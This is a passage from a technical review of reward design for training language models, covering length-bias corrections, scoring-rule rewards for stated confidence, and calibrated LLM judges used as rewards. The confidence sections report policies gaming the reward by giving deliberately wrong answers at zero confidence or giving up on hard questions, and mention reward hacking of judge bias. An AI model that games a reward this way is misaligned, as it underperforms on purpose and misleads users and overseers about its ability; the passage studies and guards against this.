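The main objection to both methods is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. Huang and colleagues' derivation assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. Suppose that every extra 100 characters adds 0.10 points of real quality and 0.05 points of bias. The fitted curve rises by 0.15 points per 100 characters, and subtracting it removes both. An answer that is 400 characters longer and 0.4 points better then scores no higher than the shorter one. Setting γ to one third would remove only the bias here, but there is no way to work out that value from the scores alone.

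For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the regression and Fein and colleagues' projection would correct length bias in opposite directions because they define it differently. Across RewardBench 2, this reward model's scores rise with length, with a correlation of 0.37. A curve fitted to those scores would slope upwards, so the regression would lower the scores of long responses. The projection uses a direction learned from padded maths solutions, which this reward model penalises, and it increases the correlation to 0.44.

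The projection is better justified for maths, because the concise and verbose solutions reach the same answer. Quality is harder to hold fixed in open-ended writing. Fein and colleagues built new directions for the AlpacaEval test from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The longest answers may contain more useful detail as well as more padding, in which case the projection would remove credit for both.

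### Length terms that reverse advantages

Even a correct judgment about length can do harm if it enters the reward in the wrong place. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* using GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares responses within a group. For example, in an invented group of four responses, the length term adds 0.10 to response D's reward because it is short.

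| Response | Quality score | Advantage from quality | Reward with length term | Advantage with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.57 | −0.015 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.55 | −0.035 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.015 |

Because of the bonus, training now reinforces the worst response. The bonus also raises the group's average reward, so training now discourages response B, even though B's reward did not change. The same can happen in PPO, because the critic's value estimates come to include part of the bonus.

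Weng and colleagues measured how often GR³, a method that divides each reward by a factor that grows with length, reverses the sign of an advantage. On stored responses, it reversed 5.1% of advantages when the scores came from a learned reward model, and 11.7% on average across three sources of graded scores. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the average fell to 0.3%. Graded scores produce more reversals because many responses score close to the group's average.

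Their alternative computes advantages from quality scores alone and adjusts them afterwards:

- if A > 0, the adjusted advantage is A + λh
- otherwise, the advantage stays at A

The term h ranges from 0 to 1 and is positive only when the response is shorter than the average length of the group's positive-advantage responses. The strength λ is larger when those responses have similar quality scores. The adjustment cannot change an advantage's sign. In the example, if A has 800 tokens and B has 600, the main settings raise B's advantage from 0.01 to about 0.02 and leave the other three advantages unchanged.

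Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts. They scored responses with Skywork-Llama-8B and passed the scores through a sigmoid. They measured quality as the average score on an instruction-following benchmark and the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts and creative writing. Compared with training on quality alone, their method shortened responses by about 32% and kept 102.0% of the quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 98.4% for GLM-4.7-Flash. GR³ and another method that puts length into the reward kept 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths.

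Sign reversals explain only part of that difference. When Weng and colleagues corrected the reversed advantages in GR³ and changed nothing else, Qwen3-4B kept 80% to 87% of the gain, up from 76%. Instruction following also got worse, which the average does not show. Training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1, and length control lowered it by another 1.1 points.

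Stronger settings for Qwen3-4B show where shortening begins to cost quality:

| Reduction in average length | Creative writing score | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.2 | 32.0 |
| 13.8% | 52.6 | 33.4 |
| 25.5% | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| 32.4% | 50.5 | 32.3 |
| 38.7% | 45.8 | 29.8 |
| 46.0% | 43.6 | 29.0 |

Creative writing improved until responses were about a quarter shorter, then declined as they got shorter still. This fits the view that training adds some padding, and that stronger pressure to shorten responses also removes useful content. The lengths include the model's hidden reasoning, so the stories themselves may have shrunk by a different amount.

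The method preserves the reward model's judgement even when it is wrong. If the reward model overrates a long, empty answer, that answer keeps its positive advantage. Combining the method with a correction to the scores would address both problems, but ordinary PPO would also need several responses per prompt to form the groups.

### The Rufus-Air reward stage

A simpler form of length control is still used for large models. In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), Amazon researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which used GRPO to improve open-ended replies. The reward was the raw score from Skywork-Qwen-8B, with a linear penalty for over-long responses.

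The penalty applies only when the raw score is positive. Because each prompt's offset is arbitrary, the penalty can apply to an answer that scores 0.5 but not to an equally padded answer to another prompt that scores −0.5. Skywork-Qwen-8B also penalised verbose maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' test, so adding the explicit penalty may penalise verbosity twice on some prompts.

The choice of prompts affected the outcome. In a trial on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, other abilities declined noticeably, especially coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which cut the dataset from 112,052 examples to 75,815. Prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, weakened scientific reasoning and instruction following. Chang and colleagues link these losses to the reward model's difficulty in scoring complex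 requests.

The final run, which used the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores for instruction following and competition maths changed by at most 1.3 points, but Chang and colleagues give no before-and-after comparison for coding. They also report no run without the length penalty, so its contribution to the better writing, or to the earlier losses, is unknown.

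## Rewarding confidence against known answers

Length corrections, bounded rewards and PPO-C all adjust a score that predicts preferences. When a question has a known answer, developers can instead reward the policy's stated confidence directly, using a scoring rule, a formula that compares the confidence with whether the answer was right.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

Let s be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The Brier reward is −(s − z)², and its expected value is

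−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = −(s − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on s, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when s = p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, stating 0.5 earns −0.25 and stating 1 earns −0.30.

The logarithmic reward is log s for a right answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Its expected value is p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s), which has the slope

p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s).

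The slope is positive when s is below p, zero at s = p and negative when s is above p, so stating the true probability is again best. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence has a loss of 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At a confidence of 1, its logarithmic loss is infinite, so implementations keep s slightly away from 0 and 1. With a reward linear in s, such as PPO-C's adjustment, the best confidence to state is 0 or 1 rather than p.

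### Deliberate wrong answers

Under the Brier reward, an honest policy whose answer is correct with probability p earns −p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of 0 when p is either 1 or 0, so a policy can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Brier or logarithmic reward alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

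The usual remedy is to add one point for a right answer. The reward becomes z − (s − z)², and an honest policy's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with accuracy. If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the policy does better to give up on those questions. With one point for correctness and the plain logarithmic reward, the policy does better to give up whenever p is below about 0.65.

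A reward is safe if a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Let f(s) and g(s) be the rewards for right and wrong answers given with confidence s, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. If the scoring rule makes honesty optimal, the best expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so this condition keeps it from falling as p rises. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to compare them at the lowest confidence. The combined Brier reward is safe because both values there are 0, while the version with double weight is unsafe because it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

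Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with source texts. They removed two sources at random from each question, which made some questions much harder.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
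| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The double Brier reward reduced accuracy by a relative 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected if the policy stops trying to answer the questions it is least likely to get right. Some responses read "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on the unmodified HotpotQA questions they lowered it by at most one percentage point, so testing on one dataset can miss the flaw.

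A safe reward can still train a less accurate policy. With one safe reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33%, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The theory identifies the policy with the highest reward but does not guarantee that training will reach it. Tan and colleagues also found that safe rewards tended to produce more overconfident models when they penalised slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence.

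### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, written mostly by ByteDance researchers, derives the combined Brier reward from a setting in which the user chooses a threshold t and the model answers only if its confidence is at least t. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining to answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is 2p − 1, so answering is at least as good as declining exactly when p is at least t.

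Averaging the reward over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. Both equal z − (s − z)². Giving thresholds near 0 and 1 more weight than those in the middle produces a logarithmic reward instead.

The researchers first put the threshold in the prompt and trained with GRPO. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold and was too high even at a threshold of 0. They then asked the model to state its confidence and applied the thresholds afterwards.

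In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with PPO. They used GRPO for the logarithmic reward because it made training more stable. They also tried using PPO's critic as a source of confidence. When the only reward is for correctness, the critic learns by squared error to predict whether the answer will be right. Its prediction at the last token therefore estimates p, the probability that the answer is right, without the policy having to state it.

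The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. Smoothed ECE replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a smooth curve.

| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | Stated | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| PPO, correctness reward | Stated | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| PPO, Brier reward | Stated | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
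| GRPO, logarithmic reward | Stated | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| PPO, correctness reward | Critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | Stated | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The Brier reward lowered ECE by more than two-thirds and raised AUC from 0.786 to 0.902 without reducing accuracy. PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered all ratings, whereas the Brier reward made the policy's ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The test was small, so the accuracy differences between the trained models are uncertain. The Brier-trained policy had an AUC of about 0.95 on AIME 2024 and 2025, two slightly easier competition sets.

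A model can get a high AUC across many problems by separating hard problems from easy ones. As the researchers point out, a high AUC therefore does not show that the model can distinguish its good attempts at a single problem from its bad ones.

The critic was the best calibrated source on BeyondAIME, but it transferred poorly. The researchers tested the maths-trained models, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Brier reward lowered smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459, while the critic's was 0.665. The Brier-trained model's error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307, although the paper's abstract puts it on a par with both. The Brier-trained policy answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence was probably still around 50%.

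The critic's advantage also depends on a reward for correctness. In ordinary RLHF, the critic predicts the reward model's score, which is a weak indicator of whether a statement is true.

#### Confidence in single claims

The researchers also had the model rate its confidence in each step of its solution. The training data has labels only for final answers, so they combined the step ratings into one number and applied the Brier reward to it. One version multiplied the ratings, so ten steps rated 0.8 give 0.11, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, even if each step's rating is too high. The other version used the lowest rating, which encourages the model to identify its weakest step.

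GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. The AUC of the step ratings rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with multiplication and 0.788 with the lowest rating. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.311 and 0.258 respectively, so the ratings remained poorly calibrated. The critic could not tell which steps were correct. Its prediction dropped when a solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

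### Rewarding Doubt

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) use the logarithmic rule to train models to state their confidence in answers to factual questions. They report much better calibration that carries over to unseen tasks without further training.

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare their own method with Rewarding Doubt, which they describe as a PPO method. The version they tested was Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained for two passes over 174,000 TriviaQA examples. On TriviaQA's test questions, it had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUC of 0.859. Asking a model for its confidence without training gave an ECE of 0.693 and an AUC of 0.500.

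Rewarding Doubt's AUC is more impressive than its ECE. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only by supervised fine-tuning, on paragraphs about other topics, and it had an ECE of 0.020 on the same test but an AUC of only 0.563. Their reinforcement learning methods reached AUCs of 0.692 and 0.712 after training on about 5,600 of those paragraphs. They say this closely approaches Rewarding Doubt, but the gap in AUC is still about 0.15. Rewarding Doubt was trained on the same kind of question as the test, which probably explains part of the gap.

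Because Rewarding Doubt scores only confidence, it could in principle encourage deliberately wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* avoids this by first training a model for correctness, then freezing its reasoning and using Rewarding Doubt to tune only its confidence. The confidence reward therefore cannot make the answers worse.

### Where accuracy and calibration conflict

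The combined Brier reward is safe in theory, but it may still reduce accuracy on hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, using either a correctness reward or the combined Brier reward, which they call RLCR. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 60.4% with the correctness reward and 56.5% with RLCR.

Most of that gap comes from the prompt. When Ma and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to state its confidence, as RLCR does, its accuracy was 57.4%. Compared with that baseline, RLCR gained 1.6 to 3.0 points on the three easier benchmarks and lost 7.2 and 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 7.2 points is about two problems. RLCR also lost accuracy on all three coding benchmarks, dropping from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench.

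Ma and colleagues explain the losses with a proof that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident. They argue that right answers tend to carry higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. If training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones, accuracy rises by one point. Average confidence rises by at most one point, because the confidence of right answers can exceed that of wrong ones by at most 1. The gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore cannot widen, so the proof does not establish that the conflict is unavoidable.

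The reward formula may also explain the losses on hard problems. At the same confidence s, a right answer earns 2s more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at s = 0.9, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward, but only 0.2 at s = 0.1. The incentive to be right is weakest when the model's confidence is low. This fits the gains on easier benchmarks and the losses on AIME, but no experiment has tested the explanation, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would offset part of the effect.

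#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids the problem by using separate advantages for two parts of the response. The advantage for the reasoning and answer depends only on correctness, and the advantage for the confidence rating depends only on calibration. A low rating can therefore no longer weaken the incentive to find the right answer or increase the reasoning reward for a wrong one.

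DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is the best evidence that the separation itself helps, though it comes from one model family.

The confidence reward within DCPO is less sound. This reward is the negative absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the response's own correctness with the success rate of its group. If the two parts have equal weight and the group gets 60% right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the policy cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its expected reward is highest when it states 0.8 rather than the actual success rate of 0.6, because the median minimizes absolute error. A squared distance would make 0.6 the best statement and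 keep the separation, but Ma and colleagues do not report that combination.

### The range of confidence before training

Like PPO-M and PPO-C, scoring rules can reinforce only the ratings that the policy samples, and few of these may be low when training starts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before reinforcement learning, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems, although many answers were wrong.

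The researchers treat each possible rating as an action with its own probability. The gradient on a rating's logit equals the rating's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For a rating that appears once in a thousand responses, the gradient is therefore at most one-thousandth of the range of rewards. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, expected calibration error (ECE) fell but AUC did not improve. From an easier to a harder maths benchmark, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

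Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 equals the success rate of 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of responses at each target, so the model trains on the whole range of confidence levels. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

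*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports better calibration and AUC with five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, DCPO and Rewarding Doubt, at similar accuracy. However, a narrow starting range of confidence does not always prevent good results. The Brier-trained Qwen3-4B policy reached an AUC of 0.90 without such a stage, though with PPO and a different starting model. Checking how often a model states low confidence before training would be an easy way to decide whether it needs the extra stage.

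### Long factual answers: LoVeC

Conversation and advice rarely have known correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' method, LoVeC, extends scoring rules to longer text by checking one sentence at a time. The model writes a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and ends each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10.

The training subjects come from WildHallucinations, a collection of topics from real conversations with chatbots. Each topic comes with web search results, which a language model uses as evidence to rate every sentence from 0, entirely false, to 10, fully accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions:

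- In the GRPO version, a frozen copy of the model does the rating, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would be too expensive. The main reward is f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c), averaged over sentences, where c is the stated confidence and f is the rating, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- In the DPO version, GPT-4o does the rating. The chosen response carries GPT-4o's ratings as its confidence scores. The rejected response has the same sentences with random wrong scores.

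In a check on 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators, who agreed with each other at 0.91.

The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing its own paragraphs. LUQ is an existing method that samples several answers and measures how well they agree. The biographies and PopQA topics did not appear in training. Correlation is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy.

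| Method | WildHallucinations, ECE | Correlation | Biographies, ECE | Correlation | PopQA, ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.151 | 0.588 | 0.261 | 0.589 | 0.278 | 0.526 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.082 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.687 | 0.051 | 0.630 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.054 | 0.621 | 0.061 | 0.674 | 0.040 | 0.626 |

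Both versions had a much lower ECE than LUQ on every dataset and ran about 20 times faster because they needed only one response. The improvement in correlation was smaller and nearly disappeared on PopQA. LUQ's agreement scores were never fitted to the factuality ratings, so the ECE comparison favours LoVeC.

The DPO version has a further advantage because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the results. If GPT-4o makes systematic mistakes, a model that learns them looks well calibrated. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B's own ratings for DPO instead, ECE on WildHallucinations rose from 0.054 to 0.078, still far below LUQ's. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on using the same model for labeling and grading.

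Zhang and colleagues also compared reward shapes under GRPO, with the sentences fixed in advance. ECE was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a squared one and 0.108 with a linear one. They credit the logarithmic reward's result to its being a proper scoring rule, which makes honest confidence optimal. But the squared reward is also proper, so the logarithmic reward's steeper penalty for large errors is a better explanation. The linear reward did not push every confidence rating to an extreme because the labels are graded, so a sentence with a factuality rating of 6 earns the most at a confidence of 6.

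Graded labels also make confidence scores ambiguous. A 5 may mean that a sentence has one true and one false detail, even if the model can tell which is which, or that the model cannot tell whether a simple statement is true. Readers who treat the score as a probability would misread the first case.

### Conversation and writing quality

Of these studies, only LoVeC reports direct evidence about the text itself. Average length was 134 words before training, 131 after GRPO and 134 after DPO. Factual accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 before training to 0.73 after GRPO and 0.74 after DPO. GRPO left the sentences within a paragraph about as different from one another as before, while DPO made them slightly more alike and narrowed the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues read 100 samples from each version and found no repetition loops or fixed templates.

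These checks rule out severe damage, but they do not measure whether the paragraphs were clear, well organised or useful. Zhang and colleagues did not run a chat benchmark, and they list creative writing as future work.

The other studies provide even less evidence on this point, since none of their results show how the trained policy holds a conversation or writes a story. The ByteDance researchers tested maths and short factual questions, Tan and colleagues tested maths and question answering, and Ma and colleagues tested maths and code. The 16 benchmarks in the work on confidence priors cover mathematical and general reasoning, and the claims for Rewarding Doubt concern calibration on factual questions.

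Comparing MT-Bench scores from before and after training with a scoring rule would show whether the training lowers chat quality. Chat quality may have dropped when Leng and colleagues used more confidence prompts. For stories and most personal advice, the larger obstacle is that z has no agreed value.

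## Using a calibrated language-model judge as the reward

A language model can judge a story even though there is no single correct answer, and the model's judgments can replace the scores of an ordinary, or scalar, reward model. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge can rate one response, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer.

An early version, direct-RLAIF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), asks a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. It averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1 to get the reward. For example, if the model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the average is 7.4.

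Direct-RLAIF was meant to prevent the reward from going stale, which happens because a reward model is trained on a fixed set of responses and the policy soon generates different ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited training data does not generally solve this, because the reward model that best fits the old responses is not the one that best fits the new ones. An off-the-shelf judge was never fitted to the policy's early responses, but it can still misjudge later ones.

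Large developers already use judges as rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a judge and follows written rubrics. Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

### Why raw verdicts need correction

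Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. Judges also favour some responses because of their position in the prompt, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this effect is strongest when the responses are close in quality. Responses are often this close in reinforcement learning, because one policy generates them all.

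*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise tends to average out over many updates, while reward hacking exploits the bias.

Calibration can measure part of this error. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on software-engineering agents, uses calibration in the statistical sense, so 70% of the attempts scored at 0.7 should succeed. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as poor calibration on some group of responses, such as overconfidence in answers from the judge's own model family, and corrects many groups at once. It tests this method on pairwise preference benchmarks, not in policy training.

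Three experiments from 2026 did train policies on a judge's output. All three used GRPO, so their results may not carry over to PPO.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 maths problems. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter "decision model" that FuturixAI, where both work, built on Qwen3.8-27B. It receives a problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and outputs probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without generating any text.

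Two steps turn its output into a reward. The first asks the question with the options in each order and averages the probabilities, which cancels most of the position bias. The second is Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction:

r = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the averaged probability that the answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to 1,024 labelled maths answers from four other models, then froze both values. Their abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but the training runs used 1,024. If the two orders give 0.93 and 0.87, p is 0.90 and the reward is 0.85. If p is 0.50, the reward is 0.36.

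Platt scaling changes the gaps between scores but never which of two responses scores higher, because a is positive. The gaps affect the size of the advantages in these runs, which used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers to a problem are right and score between 0.93 and 0.97, their advantages stay within about 0.04 of zero. If four right answers score 0.9 and four wrong ones score 0.1, the advantages are 0.4 and −0.4. Ordinary GRPO would scale both sets of advantages to about the same size.

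#### Calibration on the policy's own samples

Most tests of judge calibration use a fixed benchmark. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead checked every response the policy wrote during training against the answer key, but did not use the result as a reward. Each run produced 25,600 responses over 100 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems at each step.

The table compares the decision model with an ordinary judge. Both use the same backbone, prompt, order-averaging and Platt procedure, but the ordinary judge reads the next-token probabilities of the option letters. MATH500 is a held-out set of 500 problems. The paper writes AUC as AUROC.

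| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE in training | AUC in training | Average reward minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | | |

The decision model's reward separated right from wrong answers very well and stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The steady gap is evidence against reward hacking, although 100 steps is a short run.

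The random reward helps rule out the possibility that training with any reward would have improved this model. The comparison with the ordinary judge is less informative about calibration than the paper's title suggests, because both judges went through the same Platt procedure. The difference between them comes from the training that produced the decision model. No run used uncalibrated probabilities, so the effect of the calibration step on the policy is unknown.

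#### Why the better reward helped only a little

The decision model's error was about half the ordinary judge's, but the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points more accurate (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small gain to the 57% of groups in which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, so a judge that is better at telling right from wrong could not help in those groups.

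Groups with a single right answer are a stricter test than the overall AUC, which again mixes easy and hard problems. In these groups, the decision model gave the right answer the top score 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge did so 52.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

#### Hard problems

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. An answer key gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so they added partial credit. The judge estimated which step of a failed solution contained the first error, and the solution received up to half a point based on the share of its steps that came before that error.

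MATH500 accuracy rose to 74.1% with the judge alone, 75.3% with the answer key and 75.7% with the answer key plus partial credit. The differences between the three are within the noise, but the judge's calibration clearly got worse. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were.

The frozen Platt parameters probably explain much of this. They were fitted on a set of answers of which 36% were right. Given equally strong evidence, a response that should score 0.50 when 36% of answers are right should score only 0.27 when 17% are. The difference in base rates could also explain the slight underconfidence in the first experiment, where the policy was right much more than 36% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

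#### Beyond problems with answer keys

The judge never saw the answer key, but the experiment needed tasks with answer keys to fit and check the calibration. Calibration varied even among these tasks. When the decision model gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74% of programs were correct, compared with 87% of maths answers.

On preference benchmarks, which are closer to open-ended writing, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did better than the decision model. It chose the better response in 95.1% of cases on RM-Bench and 89.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 89.1% and 85.2% for the decision model. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with the scalar model, so its performance as a reward in this set-up is untested.

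To use the method for stories, developers would have to replace "Is the final answer correct?" with a question such as "Would a reader prefer this to the reference?" They would then need human judgments of the policy's own stories to fit and check the calibration.

### Ranking-Based Reward Construction

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained policies on open-ended instructions without using probabilities. Their judge writes out its reasoning and then names the better of two responses. The reasoning has usually determined the choice by then, so the probability of the final word is a poor measure of how close the two responses were in quality. In a related judge that rates single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

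Their method, ranking-based reward construction, counts wins instead. It has two versions:

- **Self-competitive ranking** compares the policy's eight responses to a prompt with one another. Each response earns 0.1 for every other response it beats.
- **Anchor-guided ranking** compares each response with eight fixed responses from a reference model, called anchors, and pays 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

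Either version can ask the judge eight times per comparison and take the majority verdict. The responses appear in random order, which turns position bias into noise. A bias towards long answers would remain, because a long answer has the advantage in every comparison.

For self-competitive ranking, Wang and colleagues are only partly right that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. Whenever the verdicts form a consistent order, the eight rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and GRPO turns them into the same advantages, from −1.53 to 1.53. Eight nearly identical poems therefore get the same spread of advantages as one excellent poem and seven bad ones.

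Anchors preserve more information, because two similar responses can beat the same number of anchors and tie. The share of anchors a response beats also estimates its chance of beating a random response from the reference model. This is close to the quantile reward in *InfAlign*, but it uses verdicts instead of scores and eight references instead of 100. With only eight references the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the true chance is 0.6.

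#### Results in open conversation

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to reason before it answers. The scalar reward model and the judge both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from the same 40,500 human preferences. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure win rates against a version of GPT-4, and WildBench scores responses to real user requests from 0 to 100.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
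|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Anchor-guided ranking, majority of eight | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

With majority voting, anchor-guided ranking beat the scalar reward model by 8.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, 3.8 on Arena-Hard v2 and 10.0 on WildBench. By a simple binomial calculation, the smallest detectable gap is about 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard v2, so the Arena-Hard gain is only slightly above that threshold. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with smaller 3B reward models, the gains on the same benchmarks were 8.0, 2.6 and 5.8 points.

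Wang and colleagues published an example in which the prompt asked for a rock song about compassion with alternating rhymes. The policy trained on probabilities ended the lines of a verse with "fall", "wall", "all" and "all", while a policy trained on rankings kept the requested pattern. They chose the example themselves, so it illustrates the gain but doesn't show how large it is.

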